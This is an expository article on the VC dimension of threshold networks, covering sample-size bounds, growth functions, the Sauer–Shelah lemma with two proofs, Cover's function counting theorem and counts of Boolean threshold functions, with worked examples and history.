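# VC dimension of threshold networks: counting labellings, and what the counts say about how much data learning needs

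## Threshold networks, labellings and learning guarantees

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, of a neural network is the size of the largest set of inputs that the network can sort into two categories in every possible way as its weights vary. It belongs to statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how many examples a learner needs before good results on them are evidence of good results on new ones. For networks built from threshold units, the oldest and simplest artificial neurons, answering that question is largely a matter of counting. Such a network has infinitely many weight settings, but it can label a finite set of inputs in only finitely many ways, and the number of possible labellings determines how much data is enough.

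### Units, weights and wiring

A threshold unit receives n numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the sum reaches a fixed level, its threshold, and 0 otherwise. For example, a unit with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and both weights equal to 1, computes "and" if its threshold is 2 and "or" if its threshold is 1. If the inputs are points in a plane, the weights and threshold define a straight line, and the unit outputs 1 on one side of it. With more inputs, the line becomes a hyperplane, its counterpart in higher dimensions.

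A threshold network is a set of such units in which some take the outputs of others as inputs. The connections are fixed, contain no loops and lead to a single output unit, while the weights and thresholds can change. For example, a third unit with a threshold of 1 can take the output of the "and" unit with weight −1 and the output of the "or" unit with weight +1. The network then outputs 1 exactly when one input is 1 and the other is 0, which no single threshold unit can do.

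In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1989) describe a network's size with two numbers. N is the number of computing units, excluding inputs, and W is the number of adjustable parameters, with one weight for each connection and one threshold for each unit. The small network above has N = 3 and W = 9.

A more realistic network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image. Each input feeds all 100 hidden units (units between the inputs and the output), and each hidden unit feeds the single output unit. This 784-100-1 network has 78,400 connections into the hidden layer, 100 into the output unit, and 101 thresholds, so W = 78,601 and N = 101. Its class, written H, is the set of all functions it can compute as those 78,601 numbers vary.

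### Two kinds of error

A learner receives m training examples, each an input with a label of 0 or 1, and picks a function from the class. A function's training error is the fraction of those m examples on which its output differs from the label. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, where examples are drawn from a probability distribution the learner doesn't know. The learner wants a function with low true error but can compute only the training error.

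Connecting the two errors requires an assumption about where the examples come from. The standard one is that all examples, in training and afterwards, are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, gives an example where this fails: someone trains a language model on the *Wall Street Journal* and then applies it to Twitter. Both are in English, but the accuracy can change dramatically, and theorems that rest on the assumption don't cover this case.

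Even with the assumption in place, a guarantee must allow for two problems. A finite sample misses fine details of the distribution, so we allow a true error of up to ε. The sample may also be very unrepresentative, such as the same input repeated many times, so we allow a probability δ that the guarantee fails. The aim is to find a number of examples that suffices for a given ε and δ *whatever the distribution is*. This last requirement is strict, and it is a reason to restrict the class. Anthony and Bartlett (2009) point out in *Neural Network Learning* that some simple methods, including certain nearest-neighbour rules, approach the best possible accuracy under every distribution as data accumulates, but can do so arbitrarily slowly, depending on the distribution.

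In the realizable case, some function in the class has zero true error, so the learner can always find one that fits the training data perfectly. In the agnostic case, such a function may not exist, because the labels may be noisy or the network too small. The learner can only hope to come within ε of the error of the best function in the class.

When a class of functions can fit any labelling of the training data, a perfect fit is no evidence that the learner will predict well on new data. Seldin gives an example in which a learner tries to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an odd or an even day. There are 2n students, the training sample consists of n random draws from them, and the class contains every possible assignment of "odd" and "even" to the IDs, so some function in the class fits the sample perfectly. But the sample covers at most half the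 students, and on the others the chosen function can do no better than random guessing, so its expected error is at least 1/4.

### A guarantee for finitely many functions

Suppose that H is finite, with |H| functions, and that the case is realizable. The derivation is short, and nearly all later work in the subject corrects or refines it.

Fix one bad function, meaning one whose true error is above ε. A random example exposes it, by catching it in a mistake, with probability greater than ε. The examples are independent, so the probability that it survives all m of them without a mistake is at most (1−ε)^m. There may be many bad functions, though certainly no more than |H|. The union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, then limits the chance that *any* bad function survives to |H|(1−ε)^m. Since 1−ε is at most e^(−ε),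 this is no more than |H|e^(−εm). Requiring that quantity to be at most δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1−δ that every function that classifies all the training examples correctly has a true error of at most ε. This guarantee covers all such functions at once, so the learner can choose any of them. Anthony and Bartlett credit Leslie Valiant's 1984 work with showing that finite classes are learnable in this sense.

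A single threshold unit with 19 inputs has 20 adjustable numbers, counting the threshold. If each number is stored in 8 bits, the unit has 2^160 settings and so can compute at most 2^160 functions, about 1.5 × 10^48. Only the logarithm of this count enters the formula, and ln(2^160) is about 110.9. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, adding ln(1/δ), about 3.0, gives 113.9, and dividing by ε gives 1,139 examples. Raising the confidence by cutting δ from one in twenty to one in a million increases this only to 1,248, but halving the allowed error ε doubles the number of examples.

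The agnostic case needs still more examples. Even the best function makes mistakes, so the learner has to estimate error rates. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent draws is far from its expected value, replaces (1−ε)^m. Seldin uses it to show that, with probability at least 1−δ, no function in the class has a true error exceeding its training error by more than √(ln(|H|/δ)/(2m)). Keeping that gap to 0.1 for the 8-bit unit takes 5,695 examples. If the learner instead returns the function with the fewest training errors, and the goal is a true error within 0.1 of the best in the class, Anthony and Bartlett's bound, (2/ε²)·ln(2|H|/δ), gives 22,919 examples. Most of the increase over the realizable case comes from the change from 1/ε to 1/ε². Anthony and Bartlett explain that an error rate near zero varies less from sample to sample, so it takes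 less data to estimate.

### Why real-valued weights break the guarantee

The number of examples the formula requires grows with ln|H|, where |H| is the number of functions in the class. With real-valued weights the class contains infinitely many functions, so ln|H| is infinite and the formula gives no finite number of examples that is enough.

Computers store numbers to finite precision. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, observe that a 64-bit representation therefore turns an infinite class into a finite one. This argument is valid, but the resulting bound on sample size changes with the precision. The table below shows this for the 19-input unit in the realizable case, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The first row is a restricted unit that Anthony and Bartlett describe, with weights of 0 or 1 and a whole-number threshold from 0 to 19.

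| Values of the 20 adjustable numbers | Functions, at most | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 0 or 1, threshold 0 to 19 | 20 × 2^19 | 192 |
| 8 bits each | 2^160 | 1,139 |
| 32 bits each | 2^640 | 4,467 |
| 64 bits each | 2^1280 | 8,903 |

Going from 32 to 64 bits nearly doubles the required number of examples, although the extra digits shift the separating hyperplane so little that the labels would change on hardly any data set. For the 784-100-1 network, the same calculation gives about 17.4 million examples at 32 bits and 34.9 million at 64. This requirement depends too heavily on the number format to be a good measure of what the network can do.

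This argument overcounts in two ways. Many weight settings give the same function, since doubling all of a unit's weights and its threshold never changes its output. The union bound also adds up survival probabilities as though no two bad functions could survive on the same sample. Two functions that differ only on a small part of the input space survive on almost exactly the same samples, yet the bound counts both probabilities in full.

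### Counting labellings instead

A labelling of a finite set of points, often called a dichotomy in the literature, assigns 0 or 1 to each point. In the simplest case, a rule on the number line outputs 1 for every x up to some cut-off a, and 0 beyond it. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) uses this as its first example. The rule is a threshold unit with one input, whose weight is fixed at −1. There are infinitely many cut-offs, but on m distinct points they produce only m + 1 labellings. On the points 1, 2 and 3, for example, the cut-offs 1.2 and 1.7 both give 1, 0, 0, and only four labellings are possible: none of the points gets a 1, or only the first does, or the first two, or all three.

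Seldin explains why this helps. The sample divides the class into finitely many groups, each consisting of the functions that label the sample identically. The data can guide the choice of a group but not the choice within it, because all functions in a group have the same training error. A choice made without looking at the data does not bias the estimate of error, so only the choice among the finitely many groups can bias it.

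This argument is incomplete as a proof. Functions in the same group agree on the sample but may differ elsewhere, so a group has no single true error to use in the union bound. The groups also depend on which sample was drawn. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solve both problems by imagining a second sample of m examples. Suppose some function's training error differs from its true error by more than ε. If m is at least 2/ε², then with probability at least 1/2 the function's error rate on the second sample is within ε/2 of its true error, so its error rates on the two samples differ by at least ε/2. This comparison doesn't involve the true error, only the 2m points and how they are split into two halves. Functions that label those 2m points the same way make the same mistakes on them, so it is enough to consider one function per labelling. Because the draws are independent, every way of splitting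 the points into halves is equally likely, and for a single labelling the probability that the error rates on the two halves differ by at least ε/2 is at most 2e^(−ε²m/8).

Write Π(2m) for the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on any 2m points. Adding up over the labellings, and doubling to pay for the factor of 1/2, gives their theorem: the probability that any function in the class has a training error more than ε away from its true error is at most

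4 · Π(2m) · e^(−ε²m/8).

For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give 2|H|e^(−2ε²m) for the same event. The theorem has worse constants and replaces |H| with the finite count Π(2m). For the cut-off rule, Π(2m) is 2m + 1, and with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the theorem requires 11,544 examples. That is a lot for a rule with one adjustable number, but the guarantee holds for real-valued cut-offs and does not depend on the number format.

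Whether the bound is useful depends on how fast Π grows. If a class can produce all 2^(2m) labellings however large m is, as the birthday rules can when the supply of students is unlimited, Π grows faster than the exponential shrinks, and the bound is useless. If Π grows only like a power of m, the exponential eventually shrinks faster than Π grows, and the bound approaches zero. The VC dimension is the largest number of points for which a class can produce every labelling.

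### Where the idea came from

The counting results came before the learning theory. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a report for the US Air Force, traces the central formula to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli and uses it to show that a threshold unit can typically separate about two random patterns per adjustable weight. Cover was already asking when training leaves only one possible answer for a new pattern. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, extended the result to curved boundaries, and Cover (1965), in *Notes on Classification Capacities*, studied small networks of threshold devices. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, working in Moscow, started from probability and looked for a law of large numbers that would hold for a whole family of events at once. They had drafted their results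 by July 1966, announced them in a three-page note in 1968, and published the proofs in 1971. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, finds the 1968 note more revealing than the famous 1971 paper because the note's introduction states outright that such a law "is necessary in the construction of learning algorithms". In 1989 Baum and Haussler, who credit Cover with the notion of capacity and Vapnik and Chervonenkis with its development, combined the two lines of work. They bounded the number of labellings for an entire threshold network in terms of W and N, then used that bound in a theorem of Vapnik's to derive a number of training examples.

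## Growth function, shattering and VC dimension

The growth function of a class H, written Π(m), is the largest number of labellings that H produces on any set of m distinct points. It is at least 1 and at most the smaller of 2^m and |H|.

The position of the points can change the count. Half-planes, the functions that a threshold unit with two inputs computes, produce only six labellings of three points in a row, because no straight line separates the middle point from both outer ones. On the corners of a triangle they produce all eight, so Π(3) = 8. Seldin points out that one well-chosen set of m points is enough to prove a lower bound on Π(m), but an upper bound requires an argument about every set of m points.

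### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class shatters a set of m points if it produces all 2^m labellings of that set. This is the worst case for a learner, because even if we know that the correct function belongs to the class and know its labels on all but one of the points, the last point could still have either label.

The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or equivalently the largest m for which Π(m) = 2^m. If the class shatters sets of every size, d is infinite.

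To prove that d is at least k, it is enough to find one set of k points on which every labelling occurs. To prove that d is at most k, we have to show that every set of k + 1 points lacks at least one labelling, though the missing labelling may differ between sets. Larger sets need no separate check, because a class that shatters a set also shatters all of its subsets. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, observes that lower bounds therefore often come from an explicit construction, while upper bounds usually need a combinatorial or geometric argument. Finding one set of k points that the class fails to shatter does not prove that d is less than k. For example, half-planes cannot shatter three points in a row, but their VC dimension is 3.

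### Cut-offs, intervals and half-planes

The cut-off rule, which outputs 1 for every x up to a, produces m + 1 labellings on any m points, so Π(1) = 2 and Π(2) = 3. The rule shatters any single point, but on two points it cannot give 0 to the smaller and 1 to the larger, so its VC dimension is 1.

An interval rule outputs 1 when x lies between two adjustable ends, a and b. The points with label 1 then form an unbroken run. The first and last point of the run determine it, which allows m(m+1)/2 runs, and the labelling with no 1s adds one more:

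Π(m) = 1 + m(m+1)/2.

The growth function of intervals on the real line starts with the values 2, 4, 7 and 11. Intervals shatter any two points, but they can't label three points 1, 0, 1 from left to right, wherever the points lie, so their VC dimension is 2.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis count the labellings that half-planes produce by turning points into lines. A half-plane that leaves out the origin consists of all points x with x·φ ≥ 1, for some vector φ. For a fixed x, the vectors φ with x·φ = 1 form a line in the plane of all φ, and the label of x changes when φ crosses that line. So r points give r lines, and each region between the lines corresponds to one labelling. The k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines and adds at most k regions, so there are at most 1 + r(r+1)/2 regions.

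To count all half-planes on m points, place the origin on one of the points. The half-planes that give this point a 0 produce at most 1 + m(m−1)/2 labellings of the other m − 1 points. Exchanging 0s and 1s shows that equally many labellings give it a 1. The total is

Π(m) = m² − m + 2,

and any m points with no three in a row reach it. The values are 2, 4, 8, 14, 22 and so on. Since Π(3) = 8 and Π(4) is only 14, the VC dimension is 3.

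The two missing labellings of four points depend on how the points are arranged. If they are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no half-plane contains two opposite corners and leaves out the other two, because the diagonals cross and the crossing point would have to lie both inside the half-plane and outside it. For the corners of a square, the missing labellings are the function "exactly one input is 1" and its opposite, neither of which a single threshold unit can compute. If instead one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, any half-plane that contains all three corners also contains the inner point, and any that leaves out all three also leaves out the inner point. The same reasoning in higher dimensions shows that a threshold unit with n inputs has VC dimension n + 1.

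### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

In all three examples the count doubles with each new point up to m = d and then grows much more slowly. The Sauer–Shelah lemma proves that this happens in every class. Write C(m,i) for the number of ways to choose i points out of m. If a class has finite VC dimension d, then for every m

Π(m) ≤ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d),

and for m ≥ d ≥ 1 this sum is at most (em/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. The table compares these quantities for d = 3, with the exact count for half-planes alongside.

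| Points, m | All labellings, 2^m | Lemma's sum, d = 3 | (em/3)³ | Half-planes, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 48 | 14 |
| 5 | 32 | 26 | 93 | 22 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 176 | 744 | 92 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,351 | 5,951 | 382 |
| 100 | 1.27 × 10^30 | 166,751 | 743,909 | 9,902 |

At m = 4 the lemma excludes one labelling out of 16, but by m = 100 it excludes all but a tiny fraction. So a class that misses even one labelling on every set of some fixed size can grow only polynomially. No class can grow at a rate between polynomial and exponential, such as 2^√m. Polynomial growth is slow enough for the guarantee of Vapnik and Chervonenkis to work, so it works for every class of finite VC dimension.

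Slow growth helps a learner even without probability. Wang (2026), in *The Combinatorial Core of Learning*, describes a learner that knows which m points will appear, but not their order, and must predict each label before seeing it. The learner lists every labelling of the m points that the class can produce and predicts the label that most of them give the current point. After seeing the true label, it removes the labellings that got the point wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the list, and the correct labelling always stays on it, so the learner makes at most log₂Π(m) mistakes. For a class that produces all labellings, this limit is m, which is no help. Half-planes can label 100 points in at most 9,902 ways, and log₂ 9,902 is about 13.3, so a learner predicting the labels given by an unknown half-plane makes at most 13 mistakes.

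### Proof by removing a point

The usual proof removes one point and counts how many labellings disappear. For example, the cut-off rule can label the points 1, 2 and 3 as 000, 100, 110 or 111. Removing the last point leaves three shorter labellings, 00, 10 and 11. Only 11 extends in both ways, to 110 and to 111. The original number of labellings is the number of shorter labellings plus the number that extend both ways, which here gives 3 + 1 = 4.

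For the general case, let B(m,d) be the size of the largest collection of labellings of m points that shatters no set of d + 1 points. Take any collection with this property and remove the last point from each labelling.

The shorter labellings still shatter no set of d + 1 points, so there are at most B(m−1,d) of them. Now consider only those that extend both ways. Suppose they shattered some set of d points. Each labelling of that set would then occur with a 0 on the last point and also with a 1, so the original collection would shatter those d points together with the last one, d + 1 points in all. We assumed that it doesn't. The labellings that extend both ways therefore shatter no set of d points, and there are at most B(m−1,d−1) of them. Adding the two counts gives

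B(m,d) ≤ B(m−1,d) + B(m−1,d−1).

The induction needs two starting cases. If d = 0, the collection shatters no single point, so its labellings agree at every point and there is at most one. If m = 0, there is only the empty labelling. The lemma's sum is 1 in both cases. For the inductive step, assume the lemma holds for m − 1 points. The right-hand side is then at most the sum of C(m−1,i) for i from 0 to d, plus the sum of C(m−1,i) for i from 0 to d − 1. By Pascal's rule, C(m−1,i) + C(m−1,i−1) = C(m,i), this total equals the sum of C(m,i) for i from 0 to d, which proves the lemma.

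The simpler bound, (em/d)^d, holds when m ≥ d. Multiplying the i-th term of the sum by (m/d)^(d−i) can't make it smaller, because m/d ≥ 1 and i ≤ d. The sum is therefore at most (m/d)^d times the sum of C(m,i)(d/m)^i. By the binomial theorem, that last sum is at most (1 + d/m)^m, which is at most e^d.

### Proof by pushing sets down

The induction proves the formula but doesn't show why it counts small sets. Péter Frankl and Noga Alon independently found a slightly longer argument, which Füredi and Pach (1992) prefer in *Traces of Finite Sets* because it gives more insight.

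We can represent each labelling by the set of points it labels 1, so the labellings of m points form a family of sets. We then choose a point x and remove it from every set that contains it, unless the resulting set is already in the family. Different sets stay different, so the number of sets doesn't change.

This operation creates no new shattered sets. Suppose the new family shatters T. If x is not in T, removing x did not change any set's intersection with T, so the old family shattered T too. If x is in T, then for each subset Z of T without x, some set S in the new family meets T in exactly Z ∪ {x}. Since S still contains x, the operation left it alone, which happens only if the old family contained both S and S \ {x}. These two sets meet T in Z ∪ {x} and Z. Every subset of T has one of these two forms, so the old family shattered T.

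We repeat the operation with different points until nothing changes. The process ends because each change makes some set smaller. In the final family, removing any point from any member gives another member, so every subset of a member is a member. The family therefore shatters each of its members. If the original family shattered no set larger than d, no member of the final family has more than d points. There are C(m,0) + … + C(m,d) sets of at most d points, so neither family can have more members than that.

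For the cut-off rule on 1, 2 and 3, the family starts as the empty set, {1}, {1,2} and {1,2,3}. Pushing down at 1 turns the last two into {2} and {2,3}. Pushing down at 2 then turns {2,3} into {3}. The final family is the empty set, {1}, {2} and {3}, which are all the subsets with at most one point.

The argument also leads to a class for which the lemma's bound is exact. Let H contain every function that outputs 1 on at most d points of an infinite domain. H shatters every set of d points but no set of d + 1, because no function in H outputs 1 on all d + 1 points. On m points, H produces all the labellings with at most d ones, and the lemma's sum is the number of these labellings. The functions that output 0 on at most d points also reach the bound, and Füredi and Pach describe many less obvious examples. Cut-offs reach it for d = 1 and intervals for d = 2. Half-planes do not, since their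 count grows like m² while the bound for d = 3 grows like m³, so the VC dimension limits the power of m but need not equal it.

### Who found the lemma

Füredi and Pach credit the lemma to Norbert Sauer, Micha Perles, Saharon Shelah and, "in an implicit form", Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Vapnik and Chervonenkis published the first version, without proof, in their 1968 note, and the journal received their full paper in May 1969. Bottou (2024), in *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma*, describes how the others reached the result. Sauer's 1972 paper gives as its only motivation a question passed on by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sauer later told Bottou that Erdős had raised it on a visit to Calgary and that the proof took a few weeks at most. Shelah came to the result from mathematical logic. In Bottou's earlier essay, Sauer repeats a story that Shelah asked Perles for a proof and got one,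 that both forgot about it, and that Shelah asked again.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis's version differs slightly from Sauer's. They use the first m at which Π(m) is less than 2^m, which is d + 1, and their sum has one more term. For d = 3 and m = 100, the extra term raises the limit from 166,751 labellings to 4,087,976. The sample size depends on the logarithm of the limit, which rises only from 12.0 to 15.2, and Bottou considers the difference minimally important for learning theory.

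### Why the number of parameters is a different quantity

For each of four simple classes, the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable numbers. It is 1 for cut-offs, 2 for intervals, 3 for half-planes, which have two weights and a threshold, and 4 for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. Wang shows that these rectangles shatter four points placed at the top, bottom, left and right of a diamond. They shatter no set of five points, because a rectangle that contains a highest, a lowest, a leftmost and a rightmost point of the set also contains the rest.

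The VC dimension of a class does not always equal its number of parameters. Zhao illustrates this with the class sign(sin(ax)), whose functions output 1 where sin(ax) is positive and 0 elsewhere. The class has one parameter, a, and infinite VC dimension.

To see why, take the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, up to 10^(−m), and choose any labels y₁, …, y_m for them. Set

a = π · (1 + (1−y₁)·10 + (1−y₂)·10² + … + (1−y_m)·10^m).

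The number a is π times a whole number whose decimal digits encode the labels, with a digit 1 wherever the label is 0. Multiplying a by the i-th point, 10^(−i), moves the decimal point i places to the left. The digits to the left of the i-th then contribute an even multiple of π, which doesn't change the sine. The i-th digit contributes π if the label is 0 and nothing if it is 1. The remaining digits add a positive amount smaller than π. The sine is therefore positive when y_i = 1 and negative when y_i = 0, as required.

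For the labels 1, 0, 1 on three points, the formula gives a = 101π. The three products are 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, and their sines are positive, negative and positive. The same construction works for every m, so the class shatters arbitrarily large sets.

The construction works because one real number can hold any number of digits, and the sine function's output can depend on each of them. A cut-off can have just as many digits, but its output changes only once along the line, so nearly all of them go unused. A class can also have far more parameters than its VC dimension. If we write a cut-off as the sum of a thousand adjustable numbers, the class has a thousand parameters but contains the same functions as before, so its VC dimension is still 1.

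### Why the log-count is a different quantity

On a finite domain a class contains only finitely many different functions. The base-2 logarithm of their number, log₂|H|, is the log-count, which some authors call capacity. It is never smaller than the VC dimension. If H shatters d points, it produces 2^d labellings of them, and each labelling needs a different function. So 2^d ≤ |H|, and therefore

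d ≤ log₂|H|.

This bound also shows that the sine example depends on unlimited precision. If a computer stores a in 64 bits, the class has at most 2^64 functions, so its VC dimension is at most 64.

The log-count and the VC dimension are equal when H contains every function on its domain, but they can differ greatly. Cut-offs on the whole numbers from 1 to N form N + 1 different functions, so their log-count is log₂(N+1), while their VC dimension is 1 for every N because they cannot shatter two points. The log-count is 20 when N = 2^20 − 1, or about a million points, and 40 when N = 2^40 − 1. Between these two values of N, the number of examples required by the formula for finite classes, which uses ln|H|, rises from 169 to 308 in the realizable case with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

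The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits how far apart they can be. On a domain of N points with N ≥ d ≥ 1, different functions are different labellings of the whole domain, so |H| is at most (eN/d)^d. Together with the inequality above, this gives

d ≤ log₂|H| ≤ d · log₂(eN/d).

When each of the n inputs is 0 or 1, the domain has N = 2^n points, and the logarithm on the right can be close to n. A single threshold unit nearly reaches this limit, with a VC dimension of n + 1 and a log-count of about n².

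## The labellings of a single threshold unit

A threshold unit with n inputs shatters at most n + 1 points. On larger sets it cannot produce every labelling, and Cover's theorem gives the exact number it can produce. The derivation swaps the roles of examples and weights, as Vapnik and Chervonenkis did for half-planes, and works in any number of dimensions.

### One hyperplane for each example

A unit with n inputs has n weights and a threshold, so each setting of these numbers is a point in a space of n + 1 dimensions, called weight space. For a fixed example, the settings that make its weighted sum equal the threshold form a hyperplane through the origin of weight space. The unit labels the example 1 on one side of this hyperplane and 0 on the other.

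With m examples there are m hyperplanes, which cut weight space into regions. Two settings off the hyperplanes label all the examples identically exactly when they lie in the same region. A setting on a hyperplane adds no new labelling, because lowering the threshold very slightly moves it into a region without changing any label. The number of labellings therefore equals the number of regions. *Polynomial Threshold Functions, Hyperplane Arrangements, and Random Tensors* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2019) also uses this correspondence for curved boundaries.

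Let R(m,n) be the number of regions when the examples are in general position: no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to n + 1 on a hyperplane. A further example adds a further hyperplane. The m old hyperplanes cut the new one into pieces, and since the new one has one dimension fewer than weight space, there are R(m,n−1) pieces. Each piece splits one old region in two, so

R(m+1,n) = R(m,n) + R(m,n−1).

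Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, explains the same step by considering how a labelling of the old points extends to a new point. If a hyperplane that produces the old labelling can pass through the new point, shifting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one way. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, which is why n − 1 appears.

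A single example has two labellings, so R(1,n) = 2. A unit with no inputs has only a threshold and gives every example the same label, so R(m,0) = 2 as well. With C(m−1,k) again standing for the number of ways to choose k things out of m − 1, the solution is

R(m,n) = 2 · [C(m−1,0) + C(m−1,1) + … + C(m−1,n)].

This satisfies the recurrence by Pascal's rule. Examples in special positions can only reduce the number of regions, so R(m,n) is also the unit's growth function Π(m). It grows like m^n, while the Sauer–Shelah lemma allows growth like m^(n+1) for a VC dimension of n + 1. The theorem is named after Cover, but he listed several people who had already applied the formula to threshold units, all with variants of Schläfli's proof.

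### Four points in the plane

The recurrence fills in a table in which each entry is the sum of the entry to its left and the entry above that one.

| Number of points, m | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit with no inputs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit with one input | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Unit with two inputs | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 22 | 32 |
| All labellings, 2^m | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

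For four points in the plane, the count is 8 + 6 = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are exclusive-or ("exactly one input is 1") and its opposite. Each corner's label restricts the weights a and b and the threshold t to a half-space, and the four half-spaces for exclusive-or have no point in common. Three corners require t > 0, a ≥ t and b ≥ t, which together imply a + b > t, but the corner (1,1) requires a + b < t. Baldi and Vershynin show that an ellipse can separate the two pairs of opposite corners, so a unit that thresholds a quadratic polynomial can produce all 16 labellings.

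### Capacity and VC dimension

The unit can produce a fraction R(m,n)/2^m of all labellings, which equals the probability that m − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most n heads. When m = 2(n+1), there are 2n + 1 tosses, and "at most n heads" is as likely as "at most n tails". Exactly one of the two must happen, so the unit can produce half of all labellings. For two inputs, the table shows that the unit can produce 32 of the 64 labellings of six points.

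Cover called this number, 2(n+1), the separating capacity. For large n, the fraction of labellings a unit can produce drops sharply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the number of points passes capacity. Each hidden unit of the 784-100-1 network has 784 inputs and so a capacity of 1,570 points. It can produce more than 99.99 percent of all labellings of 1,413 points in general position, 10 percent below capacity, but less than 0.01 percent of the labellings of 1,727 such points, 10 percent above capacity.

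The VC dimension is half the capacity, because it requires every labelling rather than half of them. It is at least n + 1 because a unit can produce every labelling of the origin and the n points that have one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0. If the origin has label y₀ and the point with i-th coordinate 1 has label y_i, where each label is 0 or 1, then the unit with weights y_i − y₀ and threshold 1/2 − y₀ produces the labelling. At the origin the weighted sum is 0, which reaches the threshold exactly when y₀ = 1. At the i-th of the other points the sum is y_i − y₀, which reaches it exactly when y_i = 1.

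The upper bound follows from Radon's theorem: any n + 2 points in n dimensions can be divided into two groups whose convex hulls meet. (The convex hull of a group is the smallest convex set that contains it.) The proof looks for numbers λ_i, not all zero, that satisfy

Σ λ_i x_i = 0 and Σ λ_i = 0.

The first condition gives n equations, one per coordinate, so the two conditions together give n + 1 linear equations in n + 2 unknowns, and a non-zero solution exists. The points with positive λ_i form one group and the rest form the other. If S is the sum of the positive λ_i, moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by S shows that a weighted average of the first group equals a weighted average of the second, so this point lies in both hulls. A unit that outputs 1 on the first group and 0 on the second would have to output both 1 and 0 at this point, which is impossible. Therefore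 no set of n + 2 points is shattered.

For n+2 points in general position, Radon's division into two groups is unique. The formula gives R(n+2,n) = 2^(n+2) − 2, so the unit can produce every labelling except the one that separates the two groups and its opposite. For example, a unit with 784 inputs can produce all but two of the 2^786 labellings of 786 points in general position.

### When a new example is still ambiguous

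The recurrence also gives the probability that the training examples leave a new point's label undecided. Of the R(m,n) labellings of m points, R(m,n−1) can be extended to a new point with either label. If all R(m,n) labellings are equally likely, the probability is therefore R(m,n−1)/R(m,n). For half-planes and 100 points, this is 200/9,902, or about 2 percent.

With many inputs, the probability that a new point is ambiguous stays close to 1 up to about 2n examples and then falls roughly like n/(m−n). For 784 inputs, 96 percent of new points are still ambiguous at capacity, and reducing this to 10 percent takes about 8,600 examples, or 11 per input. Cover pointed out that over a wide range of sample sizes, random labels almost never fit, but when they do, most new points remain ambiguous. The calculation leaves out anything that makes real data easier, such as examples of the same category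 lying close together, and the learner may still guess an ambiguous point correctly.

### Threshold functions on the cube

When every input is 0 or 1, the possible examples are the 2^n corners of a cube in n dimensions. Let T_n be the number of ways a threshold unit can label all the corners, which is the number of different functions it can compute on them. Cover's formula with m = 2^n gives an upper bound on T_n. The exact counts below come from *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (Anthony, 2026).

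| Inputs, n | Threshold functions, T_n | Count for general position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 3 | 104 | 128 | 81% |
| 4 | 1,882 | 3,882 | 48% |
| 5 | 94,572 | 412,736 | 23% |
| 6 | 15,028,134 | 151,223,522 | 10% |
| 9 | 1.44 × 10^17 | 1.24 × 10^19 | 1.2% |

The shortfall arises because the corners of a cube are not in general position. In three dimensions, there are twelve coplanar groups of four corners: the six faces and the six rectangles formed by two opposite edges. Slightly tilting and shifting a plane through one such group can label its four corners in 14 ways without changing the labels of the other four. If the group were slightly out of plane, 15 ways would be possible. The same holds with the two sides of the plane exchanged, so each group reduces the count by two, giving 128 − 12 × 2 = 104.

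### Lower bounds, from Muroga to Kahn, Komlós and Szemerédi

The general-position count limits log₂T_n, the log-count, to about n² − log₂(n!) + 1. In 1965 Saburo Muroga proved that the log-count is at least 0.33048n², and in the same year Yajima and Ibaraki raised this lower bound to about n²/2. No lower bound matched the leading term n² until 1989, when Yuri Zuev proved one of n² − 10n²/ln n, up to smaller terms. This settled the limit of log₂T_n/n², but the bound is weak for units of ordinary size. If we ignore the smaller terms, it is negative until n is about 22,000 and exceeds n²/2 only when n is above about 485 million.

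Zuev's method counts the points where hyperplanes in weight space meet, instead of the regions between them. It fixes one corner of the cube and considers only the settings that label that corner 1. These settings give half of all threshold functions, since swapping 0s and 1s in the labels gives the other half. Each setting is then rescaled so that its weighted sum at the chosen corner exceeds the threshold by 1, which removes one dimension. The other 2^n − 1 corners give hyperplanes in the remaining n-dimensional space, and there are at least as many regions as points where n of these hyperplanes meet.

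Such a meeting point is a setting whose boundary in input space passes through n corners of the cube. If the boundary passes through no other corner, no other set of n corners gives the same point. So T_n is at least twice the number of sets of n corners, chosen from the 2^n − 1, whose hyperplane contains no other corner. If nearly all sets have this property, the lower bound nearly matches the upper bound.

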